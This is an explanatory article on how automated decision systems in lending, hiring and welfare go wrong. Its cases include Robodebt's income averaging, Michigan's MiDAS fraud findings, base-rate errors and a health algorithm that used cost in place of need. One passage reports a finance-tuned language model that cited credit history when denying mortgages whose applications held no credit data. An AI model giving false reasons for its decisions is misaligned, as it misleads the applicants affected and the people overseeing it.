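# How automated decision systems fail: wrong inferences, biased data and errors passed between models

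## How automated decision systems work and where errors enter

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or gives a human decision maker a score or recommendation. Lenders use these systems to approve or refuse credit, employers to choose whom to interview, and public agencies to select benefit claims or tax returns for investigation. Many use machine learning, in which an algorithm finds a statistical pattern in records of earlier cases and the system applies that pattern to new ones.

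It is hard to establish how many organisations do this, because surveys often count any use of AI. For hiring, SHRM, an American association of human resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*, and 27% reported AI in recruiting. For lending, the European Central Bank (ECB) has data on the largest banks in the euro area, which it supervises. Its *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) covers ten banks that score credit with AI, about 67% of the supervised banks that report doing so in live use, which implies a total of about 15. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that 110 supervised banks provided data for 2024, so the share is roughly one in seven. That may understate how many banks are exposed to the same errors, because they note that it was still unclear whether logistic regression, an older statistical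 method for estimating the probability of an outcome, counts as AI under EU law, and a bank that scores applicants with it can make nearly all the same mistakes.

### From the question to the training data

In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) object to the common explanation that automated decision systems fail because their data is biased. They argue that this explanation treats data as fixed and separate from the process that produced it. They follow a hypothetical loan-approval system from the first choice of data to the system's daily use. A system that screens job applications goes through much the same steps.

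The lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay. What the decision maker wants to know is called the target. Nobody can observe it on the day of the application, so the lender substitutes an outcome recorded in past borrowers' files, such as whether each of them missed three monthly payments within two years. This recorded outcome is called the label, and it doesn't always match the target. For example, a borrower who missed three payments during a hospital stay and later paid in full is labeled a defaulter.

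An employer wants to know whether an applicant would do the job well, but a label for this is harder to find. The company might use supervisors' ratings of current staff, whether past employees stayed a year, or whether recruiters chose to hire past applicants. Only the supervisors' ratings come close to measuring how well someone does the job.

The features come next. These are the facts about each case that the model uses to make its prediction. Suresh and Guttag suggest debt history, number of credit cards, income and occupation. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) uses real American mortgage applications. The public records of these applications include the debt-to-income ratio (the share of income that goes on debt payments) and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value), but not credit scores or savings, which a real underwriter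 would look at. In hiring, many features begin as free text. Résumé-parsing software turns a document into fields such as employer, dates and degree, and matching software compares these fields with the job description. SHRM lists both among the uses of AI in human resources.

The training data are the past cases, with features and label, from which the model learns. Someone has to choose whose cases to include. For the loan system, Suresh and Guttag mention residents of the state, people who have applied for loans before, and people with credit cards, which are three rather different populations. Someone also has to clean the records, for instance by filling gaps in credit histories with estimates or by grouping medical specialities under the heading "physician". Once the specialities are grouped, no later step can recover the differences between them.

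Suppose the lender ends up with 1,000 records. In Suresh and Guttag's example, the team fits its models on 600 of them, uses 100 to choose between the models, and keeps 300 for a final test. The final test shows whether the model works on records that weren't used to build it, but not whether the label was a good one, because the test records have the same kind of label as the rest. A model could predict missed payments perfectly in all 300 and still be wrong about who eventually repays.

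### From the score to the decision

The model gives each new applicant a score, a number that estimates how likely they are to repay. The lender sets a threshold and approves applicants who score above it. Here "positive" means "will repay", so a false positive is an applicant who scores above the threshold and then defaults, and a false negative is an applicant the lender refuses who would have repaid.

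Suppose 900 of 1,000 loan applicants would repay. This 90% is the base rate, which is how common the predicted outcome is in the population the system judges. The lender earns $500 on each repaid loan and loses $5,000 on each default. The following figures, which are invented but consistent, compare two thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, and repay | 780 | 650 |
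| Approved, and default (false positives) | 40 | 20 |
| Refused, would have repaid (false negatives) | 120 | 250 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 60 | 80 |
| Lender's profit | $190,000 | $225,000 |

The stricter threshold produces 270 wrong decisions, compared with 160 for the looser one, but the lender earns more with it. If the scores are accurate probabilities, a loan to an applicant with score p is profitable on average when p × 500 is greater than (1 − p) × 5,000, or when p is above about 0.91. So the lender refuses many of the 250 good applicants at 0.9 because a default costs it more than a missed good loan, not because the model is faulty. Suresh and Guttag similarly note that applicants may worry about false negatives while lenders care more about false positives.

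In hiring, the threshold often depends on how many people the recruiters have time to see. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, says that only three in 100 applications reach an interview, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026). If 100 out of 1,000 applicants could do a job well and the employer interviews 30, at least 70 suitable people miss out, even with a perfect ranking. Those 70 are false negatives when measured against the target, but a better model could not reduce their number while the employer interviews only 30 people.

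The meaning of "positive" depends on what the system predicts, and a single hiring process may predict several things. Some employers now check whether applications are genuine. In a Greenhouse poll of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers, also reported in Human Resources Director, 34% said they often reject genuine applicants because they suspect the applications are fake or generated by AI. In a check for fake applications, "positive" means "fake", so rejecting a genuine applicant is a false positive. If a model that predicts suitability wrongly rejects the same person, the error is a false negative.

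The last step is the decision, which may or may not involve a person. Greenhouse urges employers to have a recruiter review AI interview scores before advancing or rejecting anyone. In the ECB's workshops, banks reported that their credit models mostly support human decisions, though they sometimes automate decisions on small retail loans. They differed on what a "human in the loop" does. In some cases, the person only explained the decision to customers who asked, which is too late to prevent a wrong refusal.

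The reasons given for a refusal can also be wrong, whether or not the decision is. Agarwal and colleagues asked four small open-source language models to approve or deny mortgage applications and to choose from nine standard reasons for each denial. One model, which its developers had adapted for finance, often chose credit history, although the applications contained no credit information. These were not lenders' own systems, and the ECB's workshops found no bank using generative AI for credit scoring. Still, an applicant given such a reason might try to repair a credit record that had played no part in the decision.

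### Random and systematic error

Errors at any of these steps can be random or systematic. Random errors vary from case to case, as when a clerk types one applicant's income too high and the next one's too low. Systematic errors go in the same direction each time. For example, a form that asks for salary but has no space for tips understates the income of every waiter who fills it in.

Random errors largely cancel out when many records are averaged, but systematic errors do not. Suppose a group of applicants each earn $40,000 and every recorded income is off by $4,000. If the errors are random, as often up as down, the average is typically off by about $400 with 100 applicants (4,000 divided by the square root of 100) and by about $40 with 10,000. If every record is $4,000 too low, the average is $36,000 regardless of the number of applicants.

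Random errors that cancel out on average can still harm individuals. An applicant whose income was mistyped as $36,000 may fall below the threshold, whatever errors are in other people's files. The distinction between random and systematic error is also not sharp, because the amount of random error can differ between groups. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), an earlier version of the same paper, mentions noise that varies by group and makes a model perform worse for some people than for others. Each error is then random, but the same people are repeatedly affected by more errors than others.

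Adding more data fixes only some faults. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imaginary colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves because the original data had too few such cases. Her co-worker has a model that predicts from résumés who would suit a laboratory job, using human ratings as the label, and it rarely picks women. He also adds many more women to the data, but the results don't change because the raters' prejudice affects the labels on the new records too.

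In their notation, X is the applicants' true characteristics and Y is the target, while X′ and Y′ are the features and label as recorded. A sampling step, s, determines which people enter the data. Two measuring steps follow, with r turning X into X′ and t turning Y into Y′. The decision maker wants a function from X to Y, but the algorithm learns one from X′ to Y′. Collecting data on more people changes s but not t. If the fault lies in t, as it does with prejudiced ratings, the model will still learn to predict those ratings, however large and balanced the sample is.

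### The main kinds of failure

The failures differ in where they enter and in what would repair them.

- Faulty inference: someone draws a false conclusion from accurate data. A bank notices that customers with high credit limits rarely default and raises everybody's limit, although it had given the high limits to its safest customers in the first place.
- Wrong target: the label measures something other than the quality the decision maker cares about. An employer that wants good salespeople trains a model on who stayed longest, and gets a prediction of who will stay.
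- Biased records: the training data contain past discrimination and the model reproduces it. If recruiters marked women down, a model of their choices will too, which is the usual account of the recruiting tool that Amazon built and then abandoned.
- Missing or noisy records: gaps and mistakes leave the model with poorer information about some people. Someone who pays rent in cash and has never held a credit card may be a reliable borrower with almost nothing in the file to show it.
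- Chained errors: a step works correctly on a wrong input that it inherited. A résumé parser misreads the dates of a job, and the matching model rejects the candidate for lack of experience.
- Feedback: the system's decisions shape the data for its next version. A lender that refuses all taxi drivers never finds out which of them would have repaid.
- Shared errors: many firms make the same mistake about the same person. A job seeker whose résumé layout defeats a popular parser may fail at every employer that uses it.

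One system can have several of these failures at once. A hiring model that learned from prejudiced ratings and reads résumés through a faulty parser has both biased data and an error passed on from the parser, and repairing the parser would not fix the ratings. The failures can also hide one another. If the lender that refuses taxi drivers does so because of a mistake in its old records, it won't collect the repayment data that would expose the mistake.

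### Earlier classifications

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) instead sorts such failures by intent. It lists eleven kinds of attack, such as adding false examples to the training data, and six kinds of unintended failure, in which nobody is trying to subvert the system. An applicant who forges a payslip to fool a lender's model is attacking it, while software that misreads a genuine payslip fails unintentionally. All the failures described above are unintended. However, the six in the 2019 list have little bearing on lending or hiring. They include image recognition that breaks down on tilted pictures, but not biased records or errors passed between models.

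Suresh and Guttag instead sort sources of harm by the stage at which they arise. Their first version listed six sources and the final one, from 2021, lists seven, from historical bias (accurate data about an unjust world) to deployment bias (a mismatch between a model's purpose and how people use it). The scheme is useful to a team building a model because it follows a single model through its life, but none of its categories describes an error that passes from one model to the next or that many firms share.

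A later scheme, the AI Incident Database's *GMF* taxonomy (goals, methods and failures), is based on real cases. Annotators read public reports of incidents and assign likely technical causes, marking each as known or potential. Among the known causes, "generalization failure" has 68 incidents and "distributional bias" has 39. These counts are a poor guide to how common each failure is in lending or hiring, because the reports come largely from the news media and often lack technical detail. People whom a model wrongly refuses can also seldom find out about the error.

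## Wrong conclusions drawn from accurate data

In a faulty inference, the records are accurate but don't support the conclusion that the system or its user draws from them. Cleaning the data won't help, because the mistake is in the reasoning. Four such mistakes recur: treating an average as if it held at every moment, ignoring how rare the thing being looked for is, taking a discrepancy as proof of dishonesty, and relying on a pattern after misunderstanding its cause or after conditions have changed.

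### Averages and the Robodebt scheme

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system known as Robodebt to recover welfare benefits that it believed it had overpaid. The benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, and recipients reported those earnings to the Department of Human Services. The tax office held a separate record of what employers had paid each person over the whole year.

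The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, describes the procedure. The system took a person's annual income from tax office data and divided it evenly across the fortnights of the year. It then compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported. If they did not, it demanded repayment.

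Take someone who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and claims benefits for the next 13 while earning nothing.

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings reported to the department | none (not on benefits) | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparent under-reporting per fortnight | none | A$1,000 |

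Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone earning A$1,000 a fortnight would be entitled to only A$50. The system therefore calculates that this person was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and owes A$5,850, when they actually owe nothing.

Both records in this example correctly show what the person earned, which was A$26,000 over the year and nothing while on benefits. The average is A$1,000 too low in the first half of the year and A$1,000 too high in the second, so the errors cancel out over the full year. But people claim benefits when their earnings are low, which is when the average is likely to be too high. The error is therefore systematic and tends to disadvantage the claimant.

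Deanna Amato, who brought a test case against the government, was in almost exactly this position. She had worked full-time for the first half of the tax year and then claimed a student benefit. The policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who quotes her in Austaxpolicy, used official data to examine how common such cases were. Among people with earnings while on benefits, the share with stable income across the year ranged from under 3% for youth payments to between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. More than 80% of those with variable income had periods when it differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight. The scheme's assumption was therefore false for nearly everyone with earnings.

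In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that the law required officials to look at actual fortnightly income, and separate policy advice warned that averaging could produce wrong debts. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 left out averaging and falsely said that the way the government assessed income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the proposal and that another had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The Ombudsman had investigated the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it complied with the law. The commission cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct.

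The robodebt scheme ended after the Amato case. In November 2019 the government conceded that Amato's debt, the 10% penalty added to it and the seizure of her tax refund were all unlawful, The Canberra Times reported in *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*. In its orders, quoted in Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*, the court described the conclusion that she owed money as "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", because officials had no material that could support it.

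In the class action that followed, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each. It had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. He declared such a debt invalid where officials relied solely on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person earned at a constant rate. The declaration doesn't rule out averaging for someone on a steady salary, for whom it gives the right answer.

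Some of the 433,000 people did owe money. The 2026 settlement described below has a category for people whose debts, when officials later recalculated them without averaging, were at least as large as the amount the government had recovered. So the figure counts people against whom the government had no adequate evidence. Averaging couldn't show which of them had been overpaid.

A Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that the method had broken social security law and often gave inaccurate results, and that the demands had caused suffering to recipients and their families. It also uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they settled the class action for A$112 million in 2021. That year, Justice Murphy had seen little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. With the new documents, the claimants could allege that officials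 had known or had been recklessly indifferent.

That led to a second settlement, which a Federal Court of Australia judge approved in June 2026 (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). It provides up to A$475 million in further compensation. People the government took money from can choose a fixed A$1,750 or an individual assessment of their losses. The court expected the fixed payments to be complete by February 2027 and the individual ones by July 2028. This compensation is in addition to the government's earlier agreement to cancel the averaged debts and refund what it had wrongly collected.

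The scheme also lost money. It was meant to save A$4.7 billion but saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, according to AAP News' *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. By June 2026 the cost to the government had passed A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

### Rare events and false alarms

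A lender receives 100,000 loan applications, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its detector catches 95% of the fraudulent applications but also flags 5% of the honest ones, which are called false positives. What share of the flagged applications are fraudulent?

Many people would say 95%. But there are only 1,000 fraudulent applications, of which the detector catches 950, and there are 99,000 honest ones, of which it flags 4,950. That makes 5,900 flags, and only 950 of them, or 16%, are right. In the notation of probability, where P(fraud | flag) is the probability of fraud given a flag:

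P(fraud | flag) = (0.95 × 0.01) ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The mistake is to confuse the probability of a flag given fraud, which is 95%, with the probability of fraud given a flag. The two can differ greatly when the base rate is low. A flag is strong evidence of fraud because it is 19 times as likely for a fraudulent application as for an honest one, but honest applications outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1.

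The same detector gives very different results as the base rate changes:

| Share of the 100,000 that is fraudulent | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |

The last row shows how an accurate test result might mislead a lender. Fraud is rare, so a developer may test a detector on a sample that is half fraudulent and half honest cases. In that test, 95% of its flags are correct. When the lender installs it, the detector's error rates for fraudulent and honest cases stay the same, but most of its flags are wrong because honest cases far outnumber fraudulent ones.

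Overall accuracy is no better a guide. This detector classifies 95% of applications correctly, but a system that never flagged anyone would be right 99% of the time and catch no fraud. Even if the detector caught every fraudulent application, only 17% of its flags would be right. For half of them to be right, the lender would have to cut the rate at which it flags honest applicants from 5% to just under 1%.

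The detector is still useful. An investigator who examines the 5,900 flagged applications will find 950 frauds, whereas 5,900 chosen at random would contain about 59. A flag is a good reason to examine an application, as long as the investigator doesn't simply defer to it. If the lender refuses everyone the detector flags, it turns away more than five honest applicants for each fraudster.

### A discrepancy taken for fraud: MiDAS

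In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a computer system called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to identify fraud and set penalties. In many cases, MiDAS made findings of fraud without staff involvement, a practice the agency stopped in August 2015.

A finding of fraud depends on whether the claimant received too much money and whether they meant to. A discrepancy between the claimant's report and an employer's may be evidence of an overpayment, but it is weak evidence of intent, because misunderstanding a form or getting a date wrong can produce the same discrepancy as lying.

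The state eventually reviewed every fraud finding from the period that nobody had appealed (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that it had begun and then referred to an investigator. In total, they reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. Investigators had missed many false findings, but the lower reversal rate among referred cases suggests that they prevented some errors, although these cases may have been different from the start.

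A higher figure, 93%, is often quoted as the system's error rate, but it comes from an earlier stage, when the state had reviewed 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017). Neither figure is the share of people who had been paid correctly. According to the Talent Investment Agency, most reversals in the full review involved people who had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. In those cases the discrepancy was real, but the system wrongly classified it as fraud.

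Other reversals involved the same mistake as Robodebt. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency averaged them over every week of the quarter. Suppose someone earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, is laid off, and claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. Averaging the $6,500 over 13 weeks gives $500 a week, so the claimant appears to have hidden $500 of earnings in each week on benefits. An interim report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributed 72% of 6,872 reversals to this practice, which the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. That report covered only cases with some staff involvement, which may be why averaging is more prominent in it than in the final review.

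A problem with importing data also meant that MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. Complete data would have fixed this problem but still would not have shown what a claimant intended.

Robodebt relied on a similar unsupported inference when it added penalties to its debts. The Royal Commission, as quoted by the advocacy group Self-Employed Australia, wrote that internal legal advice seemed to rest on the assumption that anyone with a debt calculated by income averaging must have failed to report a change in income. The Commission called this "an extraordinary assumption", since averaging could not even prove the debt.

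By February 2019 Michigan had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). Far fewer people received compensation beyond the refunds. Bridge Michigan reported that a class action lasted nearly nine years, went to the state's Supreme Court twice, and ended in January 2024 with a $20 million settlement for just over 3,000 people. The claims concerned due process. According to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023), the settlement covered people whom the state had forced to pay, or whose tax refunds it had intercepted, without giving them a chance to be heard; a false accusation alone did not qualify someone for payment.

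### Causes and changed conditions

Acting on a real pattern in data can still lead to bad decisions. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the standard example, a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which are hard to inspect. But another algorithm, which learned readable rules from the same data, had found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without asthma.

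In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of other patients die, while asthma patients die at a rate of 5% with intensive care and would die at a rate of 20% without it. A model that gives asthma patients a 5% risk accurately reflects the records. But if a hospital sends 1,000 of them home because the model predicts a low risk, it can expect about 200 deaths instead of the 50 expected with intensive care.

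The model estimates how many similar patients died, given the care they received. The hospital needs to know how many would die if it sent them home. More records of the same kind would only make the first estimate more precise. The researchers chose not to use the neural networks on patients because the networks might have learned other such patterns that nobody had noticed. They instead used logistic regression, which was less accurate but could be inspected.

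The bank that raised every customer's credit limit made the same error. It relied on the low default rate among customers who already had high limits, and that rate may rise once riskier customers have high limits too.

Conditions can also change for reasons outside the decision maker's control. Machine learning researchers call this distribution shift, meaning that the cases a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. Sometimes only the mix of applicants changes, such as when a lender starts to attract younger borrowers, and the lender can see this at once by comparing new applications with old ones. A change in how applicants' details relate to repayment is harder to notice, because the applications can look the same as before. If the label is missed payments within two years, the lender has to wait two years for the full evidence.

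During the COVID-19 pandemic, the CARES Act of March 2020 required American lenders that let a borrower postpone payments to keep reporting the account as up to date if it was up to date before. The government also paused payments on most federal student loans until October 2023, and kept missed payments on those loans out of credit files for another year. The average FICO score, the most widely used American credit score, rose from 703 in 2019 to 710 in 2020, according to the credit bureau Experian.

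The records were accurate, because nobody had missed a payment that was due. But a clean record was now a weaker sign that a borrower would repay than it had been in the data lenders used to build their models. Suppose 1,000 borrowers have clean records in normal times and 2% of them later default. Payment relief adds 100 borrowers who would otherwise have missed a payment, and 20% of these default once the relief ends. There are now 1,100 clean records and 40 defaults, so the default rate among borrowers whose files look identical has risen from 2% to 3.6%.

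Some of the rise in scores reflected lower risk, because many households used government payments to reduce their card debt. Defaults also stayed low while the relief lasted. But some borrowers' higher scores depended on the relief. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that more than two million borrowers lost over 100 points in the first three months of 2025, when overdue student loans began to appear in credit files again. A lender that had approved them a few months earlier would have seen much higher scores.

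### Whether these were failures of AI

A fair objection is that the two largest cases here had little to do with AI, because officials adopted bad policies and computers merely carried them out. Robodebt's central step was to divide by 26. A lawyer for the Michigan claimants spoke of "Artificial Intelligence" after the settlement hearing (Bloomberg Law, *Triple Payouts Approved for Jobless Claims Stripped by Faulty AI*, 2024), but nothing in the state's account of its errors depends on machine learning.

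This is largely right for Robodebt. Officials decided to make recipients disprove their debts and left averaging out of the proposal to Cabinet. A more accurate model would not have made the scheme lawful, because a debt legally depended on what the person had earned in a fortnight, and predicting what similar people earn doesn't establish that. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore directed its recommendations at automated decisions in general. It called for a clear path to review, plain-language explanations, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them.

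A learned model can also draw wrong conclusions from accurate data. If a lender's model is given only annual income, it can't distinguish a seasonal worker who earns A$26,000 a year from someone who earns A$1,000 every fortnight. Robodebt would have assumed that both had a steady income. The lender's model will instead learn how well people with that annual income have repaid loans on average, which may be wrong for both of them. A different algorithm won't help unless the lender also supplies data on when the money arrived.

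A fraud model can overstate the probability of fraud if its training sample contains a higher share of fraud cases than real applications do. Developers often add fraud cases to the sample because real ones are so rare. For example, a model trained on a sample that is half fraud may give an application a 95% probability of fraud when the true probability is 16%, if the base rate of fraud among real applications is 1%. The scores stay too high unless the developer corrects them using the real base rate.

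No doctor would have written a rule that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia. The algorithm found this pattern because it searched for whatever predicted survival, without information about why the patients with asthma had survived.

A learned model could also repeat MiDAS's mistake of treating discrepancies as intentional, if its developers chose the label badly. If Michigan had trained a new model on the 40,195 findings that the computer made alone, with "found to have committed fraud" as the label, the model would have learned to accuse the same sorts of people. It could have tested as highly accurate on findings held back from training, even though 85% of the 40,195 were later reversed.

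## Measuring the wrong thing

Michigan's fraud findings would have made a bad label because most of them were false. An accurate label can also be bad if it is a poor substitute for the target. For example, an employer may know exactly how long each past employee stayed but not which of them did the job well.

Psychologists would say that such a label lacks construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what its users think it measures. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) applies the idea to systems that make or support decisions. Reliability is a separate property, the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree. A typing test that gives an accountant nearly the same score every week is reliable, but a firm that used it to choose accountants would learn little about their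 accounting skill.

Low reliability limits validity. Suppose two managers' ratings of the same staff have a correlation of 0.5, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. If their mistakes are independent and equally large, neither manager's ratings can have a correlation with true performance above the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. But high reliability does not guarantee validity, because two managers who both overrate confident talkers will agree and both be wrong.

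The final test of a model compares its predictions only with the label, so a model can pass it perfectly and still make hiring worse. Suppose an employer has records of 200 past employees, and some of the best left early for better offers. If the label is how long each employee stayed, a model that predicts it perfectly will give those employees low scores.

| | Stayed a year | Left within a year |
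|---|---|---|
| Good at the job | 60 | 40 |
| Not good at the job | 80 | 20 |

A model that perfectly predicted who would stay would pick people like the 140 in the first column, of whom only 43% were good at the job. Choosing at random would work better, since half of all 200 people were good at it.

### Labels for employees and borrowers

Every measure of a good employee leaves something out. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists three measures from different industries: sales for sales representatives, one-year retention for flight attendants, and clients' ratings for tutors. Employers can also use managers' ratings or their own past hiring decisions.

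| Label | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Past hiring decision | Whom recruiters chose | How those people performed, and how the rejected applicants would have |
| Manager's rating | A manager's opinion of someone's work | Work the manager didn't see |
| Length of stay | When someone left | How well they worked, and why they left |
| Sales | Deals closed | Treatment of customers and help given to colleagues |

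The past hiring decision is the furthest from the target, because it was made before the person did any work. A model that learns from it can apply the recruiters' judgment more consistently than they did, but can't discover what they overlooked. Wang and colleagues make the same point about medical images. If doctors cannot see a certain sign of disease, they label images with that sign as healthy, and a model trained on their labels learns to do the same. A model trained on records of which patients later fell ill could learn to detect the sign.

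Sales figures come from the job itself, but they credit one person with results that depend on several. A salesperson who is rude to customers and unhelpful to colleagues may close many deals while the company's total sales fall. An employer could combine several measures into an index, but it would then have to decide how many sales a helpful colleague is worth, because it can't work that out from the data.

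The usual label for loans is default, which treats all defaults alike and all repaid loans alike. Suppose a lender makes three-year loans of $10,000 at 15% interest, with monthly payments of about $347. One borrower repays the whole loan after two months, and the lender earns about $250 in interest. Another makes 32 of the 36 payments and then stops for good. The lender has received about $11,090 from this second borrower, a gain of over $1,000 before its own costs, but the loan is labeled a failure. If the label covers only the first two years, the same loan is labeled a success.

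Profit would capture these differences, but it also depends on what the lender charges. The same borrower is more profitable at 25% interest than at 8%, as long as they keep paying, and someone who often pays late may bring in more in fees than someone who never does. A lender that trains a model on profit may therefore prefer customers who struggle to pay. Neither label records what the loan did for the borrower, so a person who sold their car to keep up the payments counts as a success on both.

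Some lenders use labels less closely related to repayment. According to Wang and colleagues, the American lender Upstart judges creditworthiness by predicting "repayment or future salary". Salary affects whether someone can repay, but a well-paid person may still default.

### Health costs in place of health needs

The clearest measured case of a wrong label comes from American health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for a program of extra help, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their scores were in the top 3%, and it referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors for consideration. The target was each patient's need for care, but the algorithm used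 total medical cost in the following year as the label.

The researchers had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, including diagnoses and laboratory results. The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

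Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers that may have kept spending down, such as transport, time off work, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate Black patients' needs. The developers could not have fixed this problem by removing race as a feature, because the algorithm didn't use it.

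To test the explanation, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of data and changed only the label.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
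| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of cost raised the share of Black patients in the group with the highest scores from 14.1% to 26.7%. The new model was better at identifying sick patients, although it was less accurate at predicting whose care would be expensive.

The study's abstract gives a larger and better-known figure, an increase from 17.7% to 46.5%, but no relabeled model achieved it. The figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This measures the size of the gap in health rather than the effect of a new label.

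The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the researchers and the company tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

Cost was a reasonable choice because the program existed partly to save money, cost data are complete and easy to obtain, and sicker people cost more on average. The Society of Actuaries had also evaluated the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms of this type by how well they predicted cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity test would have approved cost as a well-measured indicator of how much care people use. That is true if the test's target is use of care. But when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the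 scores with diagnoses and blood tests, they were also testing validity, with need as the target, and the algorithm failed.

### Descriptions and judgments as labels

When people write the labels, the wording of the question can change the result. Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* describes an experiment by researchers including Aparna Balagopalan and Marzyeh Ghassemi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They trained pairs of models to detect violations of a rule, such as an office dress code that banned short skirts. For one model in each pair, annotators only described what was in the picture, such as a short skirt, and the researchers then recorded that as a violation. For the other, annotators read the dress code and judged whether the outfit broke it.

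The models trained on descriptions found more violations than the models trained on judgments, both for outfits and for school meals. The labels themselves differed in the same way in a third task, on comments in an online forum. Annotators were more likely to describe a comment as negative about race or religion than to conclude that it broke the rule against such comments. The researchers suggest that people are more careful when their answer could harm someone.

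An employer could easily train a hiring model on the wrong labels. Suppose its rule is to reject applicants with unexplained gaps in employment. If it pays people to mark every gap in a set of old résumés and treats each mark as a reason for rejection, the model will reject applicants whom a recruiter would have excused, such as someone who took a year off to care for a parent. Whether that is an error depends on how the employer wants the rule applied. If it wants the usual exceptions, the labels should record whether a recruiter would reject the applicant, not just whether the résumé has a gap. If it wants the rule applied literally, the recruiters' leniency is the error.

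### Tools that score job applicants

Some hiring tools have failed to give the same person the same score twice, a test that requires no labeled data. In 2022, Rhea and colleagues audited two products that inferred job seekers' personalities from their résumés or online profiles. One often scored the same résumé differently depending on whether it was a PDF or plain text. File format has nothing to do with personality, so at least one of the two scores had to be wrong.

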